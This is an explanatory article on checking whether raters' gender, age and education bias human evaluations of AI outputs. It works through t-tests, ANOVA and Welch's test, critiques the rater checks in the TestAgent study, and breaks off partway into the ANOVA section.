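# Testing whether annotators' gender, age and education affect human ratings of AI outputs

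## Why evaluation teams test their raters, with a published example

In human evaluation, people called annotators or raters score the output of an AI system. Researchers use the scores to find out whether a chatbot, a translation system or a text generator works well, and whether a new version beats an old one. Because the result depends on these scores, evaluation teams sometimes check whether men score differently from women, older people from younger ones, or graduates from people without a degree. They usually run a statistical test for each attribute, using a t-test if it divides the raters into two groups and an analysis of variance (ANOVA) if it divides them into three or more.

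### How people score AI outputs

An evaluation begins with a set of items, such as generated sentences, summaries, spoken clips or whole chatbot sessions. The team recruits raters, gives each of them some or all of the items, and asks for a score on every scoring dimension, meaning each quality rated separately. The overview *Natural Language Generation* (2025) describes a five-point scale as a common choice for generated text and lists fluency, correctness, completeness and appropriateness as example dimensions.

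Careful teams define each score in writing. For *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), native speakers each rated 810 generated texts in their language for fluency, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Very Poor") meant text that a reader largely cannot understand. A 3 ("Fair") meant clear text with some grammatical errors or awkward constructions, a 4 ("Good") meant correct text with at most slightly unnatural wording, and a 5 ("Excellent") meant text that a proficient native speaker might have written. The raters still had to use their own judgment, because two conscientious readers can disagree about whether a phrase is awkward or only slightly unnatural, and their scores for the same text will then differ by a point.

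The published score is usually an average, so it can depend on the mix of raters. Suppose that men give a system 4.2 on average and women give it 3.8. The same system would then score 4.05 with a panel that is 62% male and 3.95 with one that is 62% female. That difference matters if a competing system's score is only about a tenth of a point away.

Rater panels are often unbalanced. Of the 115 people who rated texts for *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), 59% were men, 53 were aged 45 or over, and only seven were between 35 and 44. They supplied 441 evaluations, an average of 2.21 per text, so each text's score depended on two or three people.

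Some evidence also suggests that the groups differ. In *Evaluating user experiences with an AI chatbot for health-related social needs*, middle-aged users gave satisfaction scores about one point higher than young adults did, on a scale from 0 to 10. That analysis was exploratory and its estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.14 to 1.8 points. *MOS-Bias* (2026) cites earlier research in which annotators' gender, age and cultural background affected how they labelled sentiment and hate speech, and points out that work on speech quality had overlooked gender. A team with fifty volunteers has to test the raters it has, while a team with a large budget can address the problem when it recruits. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), for example, recruited 23,404 participants across set categories of age, ethnicity,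 politics and location.

### The statistical terms

Suppose five raters give a summary the scores 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, here 3.6. The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the mean, here 1.14. The standard error measures how far the mean would typically move if the team repeated the study with new raters from the same population. For independent scores, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, here 1.14/√5, or 0.51.

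People often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error. In *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, Habibzadeh (2025) illustrates the difference with the blood sugar of 36 people, which had a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL and therefore a standard error of 30/√36, or 5 mg/dL. Measuring more people would shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly the same, because people would still differ from one another as much as before.

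Two groups of raters will almost never have exactly the same mean score, even if the populations they were drawn from do. A significance test is used to judge whether the gap is larger than chance differences in who was selected would readily produce. The null hypothesis here is that the groups' population means are equal, and the alternative is that at least one differs. The test reduces the data to a single number, the test statistic. In a t-test, this is the gap between two means measured in standard errors. In an ANOVA, it is the variation between groups relative to the variation within them.

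The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) stress that it describes how the data relate to a hypothesis, not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

By convention, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05. The tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing* quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who found 0.05 "convenient" because it corresponds to a deviation of 1.96 standard deviations, or nearly two, from the mean of a normal distribution. Wasserstein and Lazar report that George Cobb, a professor of statistics, asked an online forum in 2014 why so many colleges teach p = 0.05. He answered that scientists and journal editors still use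 it, and that they use it because they learned it in college.

### The TestAgent study

*TestAgent*, which Yu, Zhuang and colleagues published in July 2025, gives a short example of the check as teams commonly run it. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for research on language technology. TestAgent is a program built on a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. It gives people psychological and educational tests, choosing each question based on their earlier answers. It rewords the questions of an existing test as conversation, works out which answer the person meant, and asks a similar question if the reply is unclear or looks like a guess. It then writes a report on the person.

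Most of their experiments measured how accurately and quickly the program estimates a person's traits or abilities. To find out whether people like using it, they recruited 50 volunteers and had each one take both TestAgent and a traditional version of the MBTI, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. Half of the design problem in such a comparison is order, since whoever takes a second personality test has already practised on the first. Yu and colleagues therefore split the volunteers into two groups that started with different tests. Afterwards the volunteers rated their experience from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

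- accuracy: how well the result matched the volunteer's actual situation, and whether the final recommendations were right
- fluency: how smoothly the test ran
- speed: how long the test took
- interaction: how interactive the test felt

Each volunteer rated their own session with TestAgent. No two conversations were quite the same, and only the volunteer could judge whether the result fitted them. A teenager and a retired person might well rate the speed of a chat-style test differently.

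Of the 50 volunteers, 62% were male (31 people) and 38% were female (19 people). College graduates made up 46% of the sample. The five age bands were 10–18 (10%, or five people), 18–30 (46%), 30–40 (20%), 40–60 (18%) and 60–70 (6%, or three people).

Yu and colleagues accept that bias in human labelling is inevitable. They say they chose volunteers of varying gender, age and education to reduce it, and then ran hypothesis tests "to eliminate bias in human annotations". However, a t-test can only detect a difference between men's and women's scores, not remove it. If the women had rated fluency half a point lower than the men, the researchers could have learned of the gap from a significant result, but the fluency average would not have changed. To correct it, they would have needed a further step, such as weighting the two groups to match the people who will use the product.

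For each dimension they ran one t-test for gender, one for education and one ANOVA for age, twelve tests in all.

| Dimension | Gender: t | Gender: p | Education: t | Education: p | Age: F | Age: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −1.34 | 0.1805 | −1.29 | 0.1984 | 1.02 | 0.3971 |
| Fluency | −1.49 | 0.1372 | 1.06 | 0.2867 | 2.12 | 0.079 |
| Speed | 1.05 | 0.2945 | 1.26 | 0.2084 | 2.02 | 0.0936 |
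| Interaction | 0.95 | 0.3416 | −0.29 | 0.7653 | 1.38 | 0.2413 |

In the table, the t-statistic for fluency and gender is 1.49 away from zero. If men and women in the population gave the same mean fluency score, and the test's assumptions held, about 14 studies in 100 would still produce a t-statistic at least that far from zero in either direction. The sign shows only which group had the higher mean, and Yu and colleagues do not state which group's mean they subtracted from the other's. If they kept the same order throughout, the gender that gave higher average scores for accuracy and fluency gave lower ones for speed and interaction.

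None of the twelve p-values is below 0.05. The two smallest are both for age, at 0.079 for fluency and 0.0936 for speed. After each set of tests, Yu and colleagues correctly write that they cannot reject the null hypothesis, though how much this shows about bias is a separate question. They are less precise when they state the null hypothesis itself. For gender, they define it as "no significant difference" between the mean scores of males and females, and then add that the means are equal. Only the second version is a null hypothesis, because a null hypothesis is a claim about the population and significance is a property of a test result.

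Yu and colleagues give no mean or standard deviation for any group, and they don't say how many scores went into each test. An F-statistic and a p-value alone don't show whether the oldest volunteers rated speed a tenth of a point lower than the youngest or a whole point lower.

All this supports the study's main comparison, between TestAgent and the traditional test. Yu and colleagues used a paired t-test, which takes the difference between each person's two scores and tests whether the average difference is zero. The results were t = −2.56 (p = 0.012) for accuracy, −6.53 (p = 2.8 × 10⁻⁹) for fluency, −6.09 (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁸) for speed and −6.46 (p = 3.9 × 10⁻⁹) for interaction. Yu and colleagues conclude that TestAgent did better on all four dimensions, so the minus signs suggest that they subtracted its scores from the traditional test's. The evidence is much weaker for accuracy than for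 the rest, and in the main text they name only fluency, interaction and speed as significant improvements.

### How often papers describe their raters

Yu and colleagues did more than most of their field by reporting the gender, age and education of their volunteers. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract what the papers disclosed about 2,667 annotation tasks. A task is one set-up with its own instructions and data, so a paper can contain several. They checked the extraction against 72 tasks that people had coded by hand. The model's output matched the final human coding 79.9% of the time, and two human coders agreed with each other 79.2% of the time.

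Between 2018 and 2021, papers gave the raters' age for 0.8% of tasks and their gender for 1.0%. Between 2022 and 2025, these figures rose to 7.3% for age and 8.3% for gender, but each was still missing for more than nine in ten tasks.

Much of the apparently higher reporting rate for education, which rose from 22.2% to 47.0%, comes from a coding rule. Kunilovskaya and colleagues instructed the model to count education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as highly expert, and the share of such tasks nearly doubled between the two periods, from 19.2% to 37.2%. If the model followed the rule throughout, removing those tasks leaves education reported for 23 of 766 tasks in the earlier period and 186 of 1,901 in the later one. These shares, about 3% and 10%, are close to those for age and gender.

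Reporting also varies with the purpose of the ratings. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the proportion of applicable details that the paper supplied. Tasks that built a dataset scored higher than tasks that evaluated a model's output throughout the period. Papers that evaluated models more often left out how the team recruited its raters, what it paid them, whether it trained them and how it controlled quality. About half of the tasks in the audit were model evaluations, which often support a paper's central claim that its system works.

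This comparison covers how papers describe raters in general. It does not show that model evaluations are worse at reporting age and gender, because those attributes counted toward the score only for tasks on subjective or social language, such as hate speech or humour. The absolute percentages may also overstate how well the field describes its raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", and researchers who use those terms in an abstract may well describe their raters more fully than others do.

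They advise against collecting personal data when it is unnecessary or unsafe to gather, and they recommend reporting age, gender and similar attributes mainly for tasks where a rater's background may shape the judgment. Rating the speed and smoothness of a conversation is arguably such a task. Readers can see who did the rating from the percentages Yu and colleagues report for their 50 volunteers, but they also need each group's mean, standard deviation and number of scores to compare the groups.

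## What it means for annotator demographics to bias ratings

When researchers report that their raters' gender, age or education did not bias the scores, they could be ruling out any of four problems. One group may score everything lower than another. One group may make more mistakes. The groups may favour different systems. Or the panel may differ in make-up from the population whose opinion the researchers want. A comparison of group means can usually show that one group is harsher, but it can miss the other three.

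### Four meanings of bias

Specialists in psychometrics, the measurement of abilities and attitudes, have studied harsh and lenient raters for decades, mostly in exam marking. They call a rater's general harshness *severity*. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, measured it among the markers of a German-language exam for foreign university applicants. The 29 essay markers were experienced, specially trained teachers, yet their severity varied widely. For the same essay, the most lenient marker's odds of awarding the higher of two neighbouring grades were about 70 times the harshest marker's.

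Two groups differ in severity when one rates more harshly on average. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked 506 Americans to rate the politeness of emails from 1 to 5. College graduates rated the same email about 0.15 points lower than people with only a high school education.

Raters can differ in accuracy only where a right answer exists, as when they check whether a summary contradicts its source. Pei and Jurgens asked another 459 people to read passages and highlight the answers to questions. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer. People with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than people with a high school education. But the size of this gap depends on the reference answers. When Pei and Jurgens inspected 50 questions on which people's answers did not fully match the reference, they found eight where the reference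 was wrong and the people were right.

The groups may also differ in which system they prefer, which statisticians call a group-by-system interaction. The nearest idea in psychometrics is *differential rater functioning*, where a rater's severity changes with the kind of person or thing being assessed. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) treats this as a separate effect from severity, and a rater can show one without the other. The essays in Eckes's study carried the candidates' full names, so he compared how severely each marker rated men and women. The markers differed greatly in severity and showed little sign of gender bias. Three of the 29 appeared to treat the sexes differently, but none of these results remained significant once he corrected for the number of tests.

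Language models, which now often replace human raters, can show both effects at once. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments for hate speech. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. Their thresholds also depended on the target of the comment. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected from their general severity, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

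In these two studies, the relevant group is the people who wrote the text or whom it is about. An evaluation team needs to know about the rater's group. *Expert judgement of collaborative cloud classroom quality and its criteria*, for example, tests whether experts' gender interacts with the online classroom menu they rated.

Finally, the panel may not resemble the people the researchers want to apply the result to. Pei and Jurgens collected new offensiveness ratings for 1,500 comments from Ruddit, an existing dataset. The original scores correlated at 0.66 with the average ratings of White participants, but only at about 0.4 with those of Black or Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens infer that Ruddit may largely reflect White annotators' views. Their sample weakens this evidence because it matched the US population and so contained far more White people. An average of several ratings is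 less noisy than an average of one or two, so it would correlate better with the original scores even if every group held the same views.

### Whether group disagreement is error

When we call a group difference "bias", we assume that the rating has a correct value that a group can deviate from. Eckes makes this assumption for exams, reasoning that a marker's severity reflects the marker, not the essay, and so makes the grade a less valid measure of the candidate's German. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. Two equally good systems can receive different scores because one had harsher raters, and a developer who trusts the raw averages may then choose badly.

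Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, rejects the assumption of a single right answer for many language tasks. The assumption makes sense when annotators judge whether a picture contains a bird, but often not when they judge whether a comment is toxic. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, and "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention. On this view, a majority vote discards information about what people think, and developers who train and test a system against the majority label build a single opinion into it. Pei and Jurgens agree that differences between groups on subjective tasks are valid differences in opinion.

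Some evidence suggests that outright error explains only a minority of disagreements between raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI responses. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. This is a good reason not to treat all disagreement as noise, but it does not show that the remaining disagreement follows demographic lines, since two women of the same age and education can also disagree.

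Plank concedes that researchers have largely neglected how to tell errors from real variation. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that disagreement is one or the other. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to separate the two with a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds. The model discards labels that look unreliable and keeps disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining annotators' labels. This is harder with real ratings, because a group can share a misunderstanding of the instructions, and its mistakes would then also appear as disagreement between groups.

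Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, show where the two sides disagree. They model a label as a true value plus three sources of error: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. A lasting difference between two annotators means at least one is wrong if there is one truth for everybody, but it may contain no error if each annotator has their own truth.

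So the dispute is about what the rating is supposed to measure. Whether a summary includes a claim missing from the article is a matter of fact, so a group that overlooks such claims is wrong. The speed ratings in the TestAgent study are closer to reports of experience. If older volunteers found the conversation slow, it was slow for them, and correcting for their "severity" would remove information the developers should have. In both cases, the team needs to find out whether the groups favour different systems, so that it can either correct for the difference or report it.

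### Why severity cancels and interaction does not

A simple sum separates a general difference in harshness from a difference in preference:

score = system quality + rater severity + interaction + noise

Quality is the system's average score across the whole population of raters. Severity is how far above or below average a rater scores all systems, so in this sum it is negative for a harsh rater. Interaction is the rater's extra liking or dislike for a particular system. Noise is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same output again. Psychometric models use a similar sum, but apply it to the odds of each grade and usually subtract severity, so a larger number means a harsher rater.

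Now suppose that one rater scores two systems, A and B:

score for A = quality of A + severity + interaction with A + noise in A's score

score for B = quality of B + severity + interaction with B + noise in B's score

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

A − B = (quality of A − quality of B) + (interaction with A − interaction with B) + (noise in A's score − noise in B's score)

Severity cancels out because it is the same number in both lines. If a harsh rater takes half a point off everything, a 4 and a 3 become 3.5 and 2.5, and A still leads by one point. With many raters, the noise averages out towards zero, but a group's interaction remains because its members lean the same way on average.

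For a panel of men and women, the result is a weighted average:

panel's A − B = (share of men × men's average A − B) + (share of women × women's average A − B)

When every rater scores both systems, an unrepresentative panel can distort the comparison only through an interaction between gender and system, meaning that the average difference between the systems' scores differs between men and women. Any change in the panel's mix of men and women then changes the result. An unrepresentative panel can also distort a single system's average score if one group rates more severely than the other.

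Raters' severity cancels out of a comparison between two systems only if the same raters score both. In the exam Eckes studied, two markers read each essay, and different essays had different pairs. One candidate had two harsher-than-average markers, averaged 4.33 and received the second-highest level. Adjusting for the markers' severity raised the score to 4.65, which would have put the candidate in the top level. Another candidate had two lenient markers, and the adjustment lowered the score from 4.50 to 4.03, which would have dropped the candidate a level. The adjustment would have changed the level of 13.5% of candidates in the writing section. Similarly, if one set of raters scores system A and another scores system B, a difference in the raters' severity can look like a difference between the systems.

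Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried such an adjustment on a dataset in which 15 raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models. T5 had the highest raw average among the models. After they adjusted for severity and for some raters' habit of staying near the middle of the scale, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. They conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them. However, they note that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A rater who was equally severe throughout would then have shifted every system's scores by about the same amount. The ranking probably changed more because some raters were harsher on some systems than on others, or because the method required a separate statistical model for each system. They call their results a proof of concept.

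The cancellation also requires a rater's severity to stay the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common models assume constant severity across the subjects a person rates and over the order of rating, and that this may be unrealistic. Someone who grows harsher during a session will give lower ratings to whichever system comes second, which is one reason to vary the order, as Yu and colleagues did. Severity also fails to cancel at the ends of the scale. If the scale stops at 5, a lenient rater who would give A a 6 and B a 5 has to give both a 5.

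### Two invented cases

The table shows the average scores in two imaginary studies. In each, equal numbers of men and women score both systems from 1 to 5.

| Case | Men: A | Men: B | Men: mean | Women: A | Women: B | Women: mean | Men: A − B | Women: A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite preferences | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Harsher women | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | +1 | +1 |

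The usual check, a t-test on raters' average scores, finds no difference between groups when their preferences are opposite. Suppose four men give systems A and B the scores 5 and 3, 4 and 3, 4 and 3, and 3 and 3, while four women give them 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 3 and 4, and 3 and 5. Both groups have an overall mean of 3.5, so the test gives t = 0 and p = 1, even though on average the men prefer A and the women prefer B.

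A t-test comparing the men's and women's A − B differences detects the disagreement. The men's differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0 (mean 1), and the women's are 0, −1, −1 and −2 (mean −1). The standard deviation is 0.82 in each group, so the standard error of the gap between the means is 0.58. The gap is 2 points, which gives t = 2/0.58 ≈ 3.46 and p = 0.013. This tests the group-by-system interaction directly, and severity cannot affect it because the subtraction removes it.

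In this case, the panel's gender mix determines which system scores higher. If 62% of the raters are men, as in the TestAgent study, A averages 3.62 and B averages 3.38. If 62% are women, the averages are reversed.

A team can also miss opposite preferences by testing the scores of only one system. Suppose men and women both give A a 4, while men give B a 3 and women give it a 5. A test on A's scores would find no difference between the groups, even though they prefer different systems. Yu and colleagues do not say whether their gender, age and education tests used the scores for TestAgent, the traditional questionnaire, or both. Whichever they used, the p-values don't show whether the groups agreed on which was better, TestAgent or the questionnaire.

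The second study has the opposite problem. Women score both systems one point lower than men do, and with enough raters the usual check would give a very small p-value. But A beats B by one point among men, among women and in any mixture of the two. A researcher who threw out the comparison because of the significant result would discard a sound finding.

The harsher scores would still matter for interpreting A's average on its own, because that average would depend on the mix of men and women. If women scored only A and men scored only B, both systems would average 3 and A's lead would disappear.

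### From equal means to a sound comparison

Papers that use the check seldom spell out why it should reassure anyone. The argument usually seems to run like this:

1. No test found a significant difference between the groups' mean scores.
2. So the groups' population means do not differ.
3. So the raters' demographics did not bias the ratings.
4. So the comparison between the systems is sound.

Yu and colleagues state only the first of these before comparing the two tests, so readers have to infer the rest. A non-significant result does not establish that the means are equal. Even if they were, the argument would still fail at both remaining steps.

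Demographics can bias ratings even when groups have equal means, as in the case of opposite preferences. Groups with equal means can also differ in accuracy. For example, graduates might give every correct answer a 5 and every wrong answer a 1, while everyone else gives every answer a 3. If half of the answers are correct, both groups average 3, but only the graduates' scores distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Equal means also do not show how people outside the panel would rate. The oldest age band in the TestAgent study ended at 70, so agreement among younger people does not show what an 80-year-old would think of a chat-based test.

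Even when groups differ in severity, their mean ratings can be equal if they rated different things. Each TestAgent volunteer judged their own conversation. If the program worked better for teenagers than for adults, but teenagers were harsher judges, the two effects could cancel out and leave the age groups with the same average.

The final step fails because demographics are only one of the things that can bias a comparison. Volunteers can easily tell a chatbot from a questionnaire. If all of them gave the chatbot an extra half point because it was new, or because they guessed that the researchers had built it, this would create no difference between men's and women's ratings. In the sum above, an effect that every rater shares becomes part of the system's apparent quality, and no comparison between groups of raters can detect it. Researchers have to address it in the study design, for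 instance by hiding which system is which or by comparing the chatbot with another chatbot.

### Matching the check to the purpose

A team should choose its check according to what it wants to claim.

| What the team wants to claim | What could mislead it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| One system's average score | Severity differences and an unrepresentative panel | Compare the groups' means on the same outputs, and weight them to match the intended users |
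| A beats B, and every rater scored both | Group-by-system interaction | Compare the groups' A − B differences |
| A beats B, and different raters scored each | Severity differences and interaction | Assign raters to systems at random, and compare the A − B gap between groups |
| The ratings are correct | Differences in accuracy | Compare each group's scores with a trusted answer key |
| The result holds for a wider population | Missing or under-represented groups | Compare the panel with that population, and report results by group |

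The usual check on group means belongs in the first row, but teams often use it to support a claim in the second. Yu and colleagues could have run the more suitable test without extra data, because their paired t-test already used the difference between each volunteer's ratings of the two systems. An independent-samples t-test could have compared these differences between men and women and between graduates and everyone else, and a one-way ANOVA could have compared them across the five age bands. With more than two systems, there is no single difference to test, but a regression can estimate all the interactions between demographics and system at once.

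A significant result from this test means that the groups differ in how much they prefer A to B, but they may still prefer the same system. If men favour A by 1.0 points and women favour it by 0.4, the make-up of the panel changes the size of A's lead but can't reverse it. Reversals do happen in practice, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* found that the ranking of the models changed with the participants' age. The team should therefore publish each group's average difference, with a confidence interval, alongside the p-value.

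## Choosing and running a t-test or one-way ANOVA

The choice of test depends on how many groups the team is comparing and whether the same people appear in each. The team can run the test on raters' scores for one system. To check whether groups favour different systems, it can use the same calculation on each rater's score for system A minus their score for system B.

### Which test fits which comparison

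| What the team compares | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups of raters | Men and women | Independent-samples t-test |
| Three or more separate groups of raters | Five age bands | One-way ANOVA |
| The same raters' scores for two systems | TestAgent and the traditional questionnaire | Paired t-test |
| The same raters' scores for three or more systems | Four chatbots | Repeated-measures ANOVA |

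The independent-samples t-test and the one-way ANOVA assume that the scores are independent, but several scores from one person are not. A rater who scored 20 outputs should therefore contribute only their average score to the test.

Comparing five age bands with a t-test on each pair would take ten tests. If the five population means were equal and the bands were the same size, more than a quarter of studies would produce at least one p-value below 0.05. A one-way ANOVA compares all five means in a single test, so its false positive rate stays at 5% when its assumptions hold.

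Each scoring dimension needs its own test, because groups can differ in opposite directions on different dimensions. If women rated a chatbot half a point lower than men for fluency and half a point higher for speed, the differences would cancel out in an average of the two scores.

The team also has to define its groups so that each rater belongs to exactly one. Yu and colleagues describe their volunteers by whether they have a college degree, but their education hypotheses compare people who have attended college with people who have not. A current undergraduate would typically be in the lower education group under the first definition and the higher one under the second. Because 46% of the volunteers were aged 18 to 30, this could affect several people.

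### Stating the hypotheses

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, writes the null hypothesis of a t-test as μ₁ = μ₂ and the alternative as μ₁ ≠ μ₂, where μ (the Greek letter mu) stands for a population mean. For gender and fluency, this gives:

- Null hypothesis: in the population that the raters come from, men's mean fluency score equals women's.
- Alternative hypothesis: in that population, the two means differ.

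With five age bands, the null hypothesis covers all five means. The alternative does not say which of them differs, or in which direction.

Yu and colleagues' phrase "no significant difference" would make the truth of the null hypothesis depend on the size of the study. Suppose men score 0.3 points higher than women on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.84. With 31 men and 19 women, that gap gives a p-value of 0.23. With 310 men and 190 women, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so "no significant difference" would be true in the small study and false in the large one.

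Their null hypothesis for age has a different fault. They say it means that the age groups have "similar" scores, but an ANOVA tests whether the means are equal. Means of 4.0 and 4.1 are similar but not equal, so the null hypothesis would be false, and a large enough study would reject it.

The p-value also has to match the hypotheses. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction as evidence against the null, while a one-sided test counts only those in one direction. Yu and colleagues give a one-sided alternative for their paired comparison, that TestAgent outperforms the traditional test. But their p-value of 0.012 for accuracy, with a t-statistic of 2.56, fits a two-sided test. A one-sided test would have given about half that, which would be stronger evidence for their hypothesis, so the error doesn't undermine their conclusion. A check on raters should normally be two-sided,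 because a team would want to know about a gap whichever group gave higher ratings.

### A t-test on men's and women's scores

Yu and colleagues published no group means, so this example uses invented scores for a panel with the same gender split. Each rater has one score, the average of their fluency ratings. The 31 men have a mean of 4.10 and a standard deviation of 0.80. The 19 women have a mean of 3.80 and a standard deviation of 0.90.

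The traditional version, Student's t-test, assumes that the two populations have the same variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. It therefore combines the two samples into one estimate, the pooled variance. With n for a group's size, m for its mean and s for its standard deviation, the formulas are:

pooled variance = ((n₁ − 1) × s₁² + (n₂ − 1) × s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(pooled variance × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

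The pooled variance is (30 × 0.64 + 18 × 0.81)/48 = 0.704. The denominator of the second formula is the standard error of the gap, √(0.704 × (1/31 + 1/19)) = 0.244. Dividing the gap of 0.30 by 0.244 gives t = 1.23.

Software calculates the p-value from t and the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information the data contain about the spread of scores. Student's test has n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 48 here. With fewer degrees of freedom, the estimate of the spread is less certain, so the same t gives a larger p-value. With 48, a t of 1.23 gives p = 0.23.

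Welch's t-test drops the assumption of equal variances and uses each group's own:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

degrees of freedom = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / ((s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1))

The men contribute 0.64/31 = 0.0206 to the squared standard error and the women 0.81/19 = 0.0426, so the standard error is √0.0632, or about 0.25. This gives t = 1.19 with 34.8 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.24. Two-thirds of the squared standard error comes from the women, because there are fewer of them and their scores vary more.

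The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap. For 34.8 degrees of freedom the exact multiplier is 2.03, so the interval is 0.30 ± 0.51, or −0.21 to 0.81. These data are compatible with men's average rating being anywhere from 0.2 points below women's to 0.8 points above.

A full report of this result fits in one sentence: "Men gave a mean fluency score of 4.10 (SD 0.80, n = 31) and women 3.80 (SD 0.90, n = 19), a difference of 0.30 points (95% CI −0.21 to 0.81; Welch's t = 1.19, df = 34.8, p = 0.24)." Readers can also use the degrees of freedom to work out which test the team ran, because they equal the number of scores minus two in Student's test and are usually a fraction in Welch's.

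### Why Welch's test is the safer default

The two versions give nearly the same result in this example because the standard deviations are close. Their results diverge when the smaller group's scores vary much more or much less than the larger group's.

Suppose that men and women have the same population mean, but the women's standard deviation is 1.0 and the men's is 0.5. With 19 women and 31 men, the true standard error of the difference in sample means is 0.246. Student's test typically estimates it at about 0.212, because the pooled variance gives more weight to the larger group, which here varies less. As a result, about 9% of studies give a significant result instead of 5%. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the test overestimates the standard error. Only about 2.5% of studies then give a significant result, and the test also misses more real differences.

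Groups of people often differ in how much their scores vary. Delacre, Leys and colleagues (2020) cite a study of sexist attitudes among people who had read a text in English, where the standard deviation was 1.33 for men and 0.50 for women. Few researchers seem to check for such differences. Of 116 articles from a leading psychology journal in 2016, 14% reported a one-way ANOVA, and Delacre and colleagues found only one article that took unequal variances into account.

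In their statistics textbook, Navarro and Foxcroft write that Student's t-test is slightly better than Welch's at detecting real differences if the variances are equal, but may give too many false positives if they are not. *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (Delacre, Lakens and Leys, 2017) concludes that Welch's test is only a little worse when the variances are equal, and that its advantage when they are unequal is larger. The paper also advises against first testing whether the variances are equal and using the result to choose a t-test, a procedure many textbooks recommend. With only 19 women, a test of the variances could easily miss a difference large enough to matter.

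Welch's test can give too many false positives when the scores are skewed, meaning bunched towards one end, and the groups are of different sizes. De Winter (2025) reports this in the abstract of *Why Psychologists Should Not Default to Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test*, but also confirms that the test works well for normally distributed scores with unequal variances and group sizes. Curtis (2024) found the same problem in genetic data, where Welch's test tended to produce extremely low p-values. Student's test did much better on those data, and a test based on logistic regression did better still.

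Ratings are often skewed, because most people give a good system a 4 or a 5, and Welch's test can then give many false positives if one group is small. Suppose that 90% of people of every age would give a system a 5 and the other 10% would give it a 2. A team compares five teenagers with 45 adults. In 59% of such studies, all five teenagers give a 5. Their standard deviation is then zero, so Welch's formula treats their mean as exactly known. If five of the adults give a 2, the adults' mean is 4.67 and Welch's test gives p = 0.02, although teenagers and adults have identical opinions. Student's test gives p = 0.44, because it assumes that the teenagers vary as much as the adults. Over many such studies, Welch's test would give a false positive about 40% of the time and Student's about 5%.

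The weakness matters much less for groups of moderate size. With the same skewed scores but 31 men and 19 women, Welch's test gives a false positive about 6% of the time. It is therefore a sound default for comparing men with women in a panel like Yu and colleagues', but not for comparing five teenagers with everyone else. Averaging each rater's scores over many outputs also helps, since averages are usually less skewed than single ratings.

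De Winter also argues that Welch's test protects against an implausible situation, because groups with different variances usually have different means too. This is less convincing for ratings, where one group may give more 1s and more 5s than another and still have the same average. De Winter suggests comparing the groups' whole distributions of scores instead, for example with the Anderson–Darling test. That would detect this difference, but a team would then need to compare the means separately, since a difference in spread alone does not change a system's average score.

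Software defaults can lead a team to use both versions without noticing. DataScience+'s *How to Run a Welch ANOVA in R When Group Variances Differ* explains that in R, `t.test()` runs Welch's test unless the user asks for equal variances, while `aov()`, the usual function for an ANOVA, always pools the variances. A team that uses `t.test()` for gender and `aov()` for age therefore assumes equal variances across age groups but not across genders, even though the raters are the same. In Python, SciPy's `ttest_ind()` runs Student's test unless the user sets `equal_var=False`.

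### An ANOVA across five age bands

An ANOVA measures the variation between groups and within them with two sums of squares. For k groups and N scores in total:
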